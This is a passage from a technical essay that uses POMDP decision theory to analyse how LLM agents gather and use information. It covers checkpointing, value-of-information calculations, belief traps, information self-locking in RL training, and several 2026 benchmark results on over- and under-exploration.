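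A decision model becomes useful once the agent can correct its mistakes. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into shorter ones, and they estimate the benefit by assuming that the whole task would then succeed as often as one short task. For Qwen3 30B, this would raise success on the longest tasks from 34.3% to 75.8%. But four short tasks that each succeed 75.8% of the time all succeed only 33% of the time, so splitting alone does not help here. If the agent can check each part and retry it once after a failure, the chance of completing all four rises to 79%, assuming that the check is perfect and the retry is independent of the first attempt.

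Checking for errors uses turns, so an agent has to decide how often to do it. Suppose a task needs 100 correct turns and each has a 1% risk of an error. A check takes one turn and detects any error since the last check. If it finds one, the agent restores the saved version and repeats the work done since the last check.

| When the agent checks | Average number of turns to finish |
|---|---|
| After every turn | 202 |
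| After every 10 turns | 122 |
| Only at the end | 276 |

Reliability engineers can also solve this problem if the risk is the same on every turn. A POMDP is more useful when the risk depends on what the agent has seen. An agent that has just received a strange error message should check sooner than one whose last ten commands worked, which a fixed schedule doesn't allow.

States also matter because only some mistakes are reversible. Even when two tasks have the same length and the same risk per turn, an agent that can restore an old version of the code may get back on track, while one that has deleted a customer's only records can't. In the first example of recovery, being able to recover raised the chance of success from 37% to 95%. Experimenters could test the effect by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without a way to undo its changes. If the model is right about how much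 recovery matters, the gap in success should widen as the tasks get longer.

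## When agents fail to gather or use information

In a POMDP, an action can be valuable just for the information it provides. Running the diagnostic in the debugging example doesn't change the code, but it is worth the effort if the result is likely enough to lead to a better patch. We can use the formalism to work out how much effort an agent should spend gathering information and when it should stop, then compare that with what agents do.

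### What one more reading is worth

*Value of Information* (2026), which studies when agents should ask questions, takes its central idea from the decision theory of Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). If $V(b)$ is the value of the best decision the agent could make now with belief $b$, the net value of a query $q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[V(b_{q,y})\big] - V(b) - c$$

where $y$ is the answer, $b_{q,y}$ is the belief after that answer, and $c$ is the cost of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can't have positive information value if it changes neither the agent's belief, nor what it has permission to do, nor the value of its later actions.

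Suppose the right patch earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and each diagnostic run costs 0.05.

1. Patching at once is worth 0.5.
2. One reading followed by a patch is worth $0.8 - 0.05 = 0.75$, so the net value of the first reading is 0.25.
3. A second reading followed by a patch still succeeds with probability 0.8 on average, as the earlier calculation showed, so its net value is −0.05, and an agent that looks one step ahead stops after the first reading.

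The second reading alone is worthless because neither result gives the agent a reason to change its patch. If the readings agree, it patches the same module as before, and if they disagree, both modules are equally good choices.

Suppose instead that the agent reads until one module leads by two. Let $v_0$ be the value of this policy when the readings are level and $v_1$ its value when one module leads by one. From a lead of one, the next reading agrees with probability 0.68 and raises the chance of a correct patch to 0.941. Otherwise, the readings are level again. Therefore

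$$v_0 = -0.05 + v_1$$

$$v_1 = -0.05 + 0.68 \times 0.941 + 0.32\,v_0$$

The solution is $v_1 = 0.844$ and $v_0 = 0.794$. With a lead of one, another reading is worth 0.844 and patching 0.8, so the agent should keep reading. With a lead of two, another reading is worth only about 0.90 and patching 0.941, so it should patch. This policy takes 2.9 readings on average and finds the right module 94% of the time.

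Some practical methods use the one-step test. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) compares stopping now with acquiring one more tool and then stopping, and continues if the extra value per unit of cost is high enough. Applied to the second reading, this comparison shows no extra value, so the agent would stop however low the diagnostic's cost was.

The difference between 0.794 and 0.75 is hard to detect from scores, because an experimenter would need about 460 attempts with each policy before the expected gap reached two standard errors. The experimenter could tell the policies apart much sooner by their behaviour, since the better one never patches after a single reading.

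### Three failures to expect

The value of 0.794 assumes an agent with correct beliefs that looks far enough ahead. Each departure from that ideal produces a recognisable failure.

An agent acts too early if it looks only one step ahead or trusts its evidence too much. If it thinks the diagnostic is right 99% of the time, it will patch after one reading, expecting a 99% chance of success when the true chance is 80%. In the tiger problem, GPT-4o opened a door after one reading unless a separate program computed its belief.

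An agent that doesn't update its belief on the answers it receives will repeat uninformative queries. Its belief stays at 0.5, where another reading always seems to be worth 0.25, so it runs the diagnostic again. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that some agents continue even after recognising that a query was useless. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, but its stopping point did not depend on the evidence. Stating the stopping rule or the cost of a query did not fix this either.

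An agent that ignores every reading that contradicts its first one never revises a wrong belief. The first reading is wrong with probability 0.2, so this agent succeeds with probability 0.8 however long it investigates. More diagnostic runs would help an agent that acts too early, but not this one.

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a model that, before training, inspected too much in one task and too little in another. In the first task, the untrained model inspected all 14 options at a cost of 134 and chose one worth 93.29, a net loss of 40.71, even though it had found that option in its first few inspections. After training, the model chose the same option after eight inspections costing 27, for a net gain of 66.29. In the second task, the untrained model began buying stock before it had inspected everything and could no longer afford the most valuable item.

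### Dividing a budget of noisy measurements

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) reports the closest test to the debugging example. In its simulated laboratory, an agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. Each reading is the candidate's true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value. The agent must choose between measuring a new candidate and repeating an earlier measurement. The prompt contains every earlier order and reading.

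Only 7% of candidates work at all. If the agent orders a measurement of one that doesn't, the environment rejects the order and prompts the agent for a replacement. The agent loses the measurement only if three replacements also fail. At the end, the agent names one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value, which is at most 8.76. The table gives results on an artificial landscape and on GB1, a set of real protein measurements with disguised names. The scripted rule tries small changes to its best candidate and repeats a fixed number of measurements per round.

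| Agent | Repeats, artificial | Final choice, artificial | Repeats, GB1 | Final choice, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

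Every model made a worse final choice than the scripted rule on the artificial landscape, but the margins were small, and Karim and Keon chose the rule's number of repeats after seeing which number worked best. The gaps were much larger on GB1, where DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign.

The first three models in the table repeated measurements far too often. Even when Karim and Keon removed the noise, so that a second reading added no information, these models spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats. Some repeats replaced orders that had failed at random, but only about 15% of valid orders failed this way.

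Poor belief tracking could explain the repeated measurements if the models lost count of their readings. Karim and Keon tested this by adding a running summary of each candidate's average and standard error, which changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced repeats in all three models, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap to the scripted rule for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. These models had trouble thinking of new candidates to measure. A POMDP takes the set of actions as given, so it doesn't describe this difficulty, which a language model faces whenever it has to come up with its own options.

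Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake. On the artificial landscape, it often chose a candidate because of a single lucky measurement. As a result, its final choice was on average 0.38 worse than the best candidate it had measured, compared with 0.23 for the scripted rule. Replacing its last round with repeat measurements of its leading candidates recovered only about a quarter of the loss from choosing the wrong one.

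Agents also settle too soon in other tasks. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searching for the highest point of an unknown function often committed early to a local peak and used most of their remaining queries near it. Simple scripted strategies did better on every task and at every budget.

### Steps that no longer reduce error

Some agents keep gathering information without getting closer to the truth. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, measure the error of a belief by

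$$\Psi(b) = -\log b(s^*)$$

where $s^*$ is the true state. If the bug is in A, beliefs in A of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have errors of 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61. A belief-trap region is a set of beliefs that the agent never leaves once it enters, and in which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(b_{t+1}) \mid b_t\big] \ge \Psi(b_t)$$

so another step doesn't reduce the error on average. An agent that counts only readings that agree with its first one enters such a region whenever that first reading is wrong.

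Zou and colleagues prove that agents become trapped once their error passes a threshold. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes in updating grow at least in proportion to the existing error. An agent that thinks the diagnostic is 99% accurate doesn't satisfy this assumption. Its expected error rises from 0.69 to 0.93 after one reading, but falls to 0.59 after two and keeps falling. To support the assumption, Zou and colleagues estimated the update errors of two Qwen2.5 models on a task about inferring a user's film preferences, and found that the errors grew as the proof assumes.

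A long useless ending can also distort training. If an agent asks a good question early and then wanders until it fails, the wandering can make the good question look harmful. T³, the method in the paper, therefore cuts training attempts short when progress stalls. A model's entry into a belief trap can't be observed directly, so T³ uses indirect signs. In a number-guessing game, it ends the attempt when the agent makes a guess that earlier feedback has ruled out. In a task where the agent must identify hidden logic circuits, it ends the attempt when three turns in a row eliminate no candidates. In both cases, the training program works out which answers remain possible, so it needs no access to the model's own belief.

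Zou and colleagues also tried cutting attempts at random. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO, using the best of the three random-cutting rates for each task.

| When training cuts an attempt | Circuits | Film preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61.7% | 42.0% |
| At random | 69.0% | 44.7% |
| When progress stalls | 77.8% | 49.0% |

Cutting attempts short at random produced 7 of the 16 points gained on circuits and 3 of the 7 on preferences. Shorter attempts therefore help even if the training program doesn't track beliefs, but choosing the right moment to cut seems to account for more than half of the gain. The comparison on preferences favours T³, because its rule there uses the user's true preferences and random cutting doesn't. The benefit also varied widely with the training algorithm. With GRPO, T³ raised success at number guessing from 61.3% to 91.4%, but on circuits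 only from 79.3% to 81.3%.

### Queries and beliefs that hold each other back

An agent needs to choose good queries and use the answers, and a weakness in one can prevent training from improving the other. In the debugging example, let $q$ be the probability that the agent runs the diagnostic once before patching, and $f$ the probability that it then follows the reading. Its expected reward is

$$J = 0.5(1-q) + q(0.2 + 0.6f - 0.05)$$

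The effect of a small increase in each probability is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 0.6f - 0.35, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial f} = 0.6q$$

If the agent follows fewer than 58% of its readings, running the diagnostic lowers its reward, so training makes it run the diagnostic less often. But an agent that rarely runs the diagnostic has little chance to learn to follow the readings. Suppose the agent follows half of the readings at first, and training changes each probability in proportion to its effect on the reward. The agent must then start out running the diagnostic in more than about 8% of attempts. Otherwise it stops running the diagnostic before it learns to use the results, and ends with a reward of 0.5 instead of the 0.75 it could have reached.

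Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, report this kind of trap in real training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to infer preferences and to diagnose simulated patients by asking questions. Rewards rose, but the questions did not become more informative. To find out why, they kept the same questions and had a stronger system, such as a frontier model or a set of handwritten rules, interpret the answers. Reward then depended much more on the quality of the questions, whereas good questions had brought little reward when the agent interpreted the answers itself.

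Another test replaced every patient's answer with "Unknown". Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 30.5% before reinforcement learning, but only from 61.0% to 55.5% afterwards. The trained agent also kept to its initial judgment more often, with a consistency score of 92.8 compared with 78.7. It had become better at diagnosis while relying less on what patients said. This reduced reliance could be partly legitimate, because an agent that reads the initial case description better has less need to ask questions.

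Their remedy, AReW, labels individual steps as helpful or unhelpful and adjusts their credit:

$$\hat{A}_t \leftarrow A_t + \lambda u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is positive for helpful steps and negative for unhelpful ones. It sums to zero over an attempt, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A question is helpful if it produces new information, and a belief update is helpful if it raises the agent's stated confidence in the right answer. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

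| Task | Ordinary PPO | Labels on questions | Labels on questions and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes per question | 24.0% | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 18.3% | 32.0% | 80.3% |
| Medical diagnosis | 50.5% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| Hard troubleshooting | 21.3% | 36.0% | 42.3% |

The second row fits the idea of a mutual limit especially well, since better questions alone raised success by 14 points, while better questions and better updates together raised it by 62. However, the labels add information to training, including the right answer, so some of the gain would be likely even without a mutual limit.

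The results also vary considerably between runs. On the task in the second row, Zou and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random. Success was 40.0% with a tenth of the labels flipped but 65.0% with a fifth flipped. With half flipped, the labels carry no information, so the theory predicts no benefit, but success was still 30.3%.

### Measuring exploration from behaviour alone

An agent can fail because it never looks for the information it needs or because it doesn't act on what it has found. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures without looking inside the model. The agents moved around a grid to find and complete subtasks, some of which could be done only after others. The subtasks had random names, so the models couldn't guess the order.

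At each step, the measure lists the useful destinations, which are unvisited cells, places where the agent can now complete a subtask, or both. A move that brings the agent no closer to any of them is an error. Since an agent could still go back and forth between two destinations forever, the measure also keeps a score

$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

where $c_t$ counts loops the agent has closed since it last made progress, and $e_t$ and $n_t$ count uses of the same connection or cell beyond the second. When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises this score is also an error. It counts as an exploration error if the agent needed to find something new, an exploitation error if it needed to act on what it knew, and both if either would have helped.

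Exploration errors explained almost all the variation in success across 13 models ($R^2 = 0.947$ on a logarithmic scale), while exploitation errors explained almost none ($R^2 = 0.006$). This is partly because an agent can't finish the task without finding the required places. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in every episode.

Adding a structured summary to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63.0% to 92.6% and cut its exploration error from 0.297 to 0.053. Everything in the summary followed from observations the model had already received, so it had failed to use information it had. In the laboratory experiment, a summary of readings barely helped, but a list of untried candidates did. Park and colleagues' summary included a similar list of reachable cells that the agent had not yet visited. In both experiments, models may have benefited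 more from a reminder of their options than from a reminder of their evidence. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) likewise finds that agents are limited more by too little exploration than by poor recall of what they have seen.

### Evidence that agents gather and ignore

Ríos-García and colleagues looked for similar failures in agents doing scientific work. They classified each step of an agent's written reasoning as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief, and recorded how the steps were connected. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

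In 68% of attempts, the agent gathered evidence and then did not use it. The agent never updated a belief in 71% of attempts, and it revised a hypothesis in response to refuting evidence in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the attempts, and it agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25.

These figures are shares of attempts with at least one such lapse, not shares of evidence ignored. Ignoring a result can also be harmless if the result could not have changed the next action. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks where the agent mainly had to follow a procedure. The 60% rate in tasks that required testing hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions, is more worrying. This method would also miss any evidence that models used without mentioning it.

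In a further experiment, agents started from the first steps of an earlier successful attempt. One or two steps were enough to improve results in building machine-learning models. But on tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from spectra, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole attempt.

### Methods that widen the search

A common way to encourage exploration is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, but different words can lead to the same action. *DORA Explorer* makes the model list several actions at once, discards those already tried in the same situation, and samples from the rest. The sampling favors actions to which the model assigns higher probability, and this preference can grow stronger over time.

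In a test with slot machines, Llama-3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7 stopped playing the best machine by the halfway point in 18 of 20 runs and never returned to it. DORA avoided this in every run. Over 500 plays, it earned 28.7 units less reward than always choosing the best machine would have. The shortfall was 86.9 for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.0, 34.6 at 1.5, and 17.6 for UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, DORA raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 31.4% to 45.5%.

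Szot and colleagues make their model explore more widely during training. They sample its strategies at a higher temperature than its actions, and sometimes show it a failed strategy before it proposes another. Given 2,048 attempts at each coding problem, the untrained model solved only 69% of the problems at least once. The trained model's success rate was 73%, so it must have learned to solve some problems that the untrained model had failed in every attempt.

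### Whether the formalism predicted these failures

A POMDP by itself predicts none of these failures, because it describes what an agent should do. It is equally compatible with agents that measure too much and agents that measure too little, and Karim and Keon found both. The papers on belief traps and self-locking also present theories developed to explain failures that researchers had already seen.

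Adding a specific fault to the ideal agent produces predictions, some of which experiments could have contradicted. Cutting attempts when progress stalled worked better than cutting them at random, which is evidence that belief traps matter. The main support for the explanation of self-locking is that a stronger interpreter strengthened the link between good questions and reward. One prediction did fail. If models repeated measurements because they had lost track of their readings, the running summary should have reduced the repeats, but it did not.

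A more demanding test would vary the price of a diagnostic run, state it in the prompt, and count how often the agent runs the diagnostic. Those counts could then be compared with how often the agent should run it at each price, which can be calculated beforehand by solving the POMDP.

| Cost of a run | Best policy | Average runs | Runs by an agent that looks one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Patch at once | 0 | 0 |
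| 0.10 | Patch after one reading | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | Read until one module leads by two | 2.9 | 1 |
| 0.02 | Read until one module leads by three | 4.8 | 1 |

If an agent ran the diagnostic equally often at all four prices, it would not be weighing information against its cost, and correcting its beliefs would not change that.
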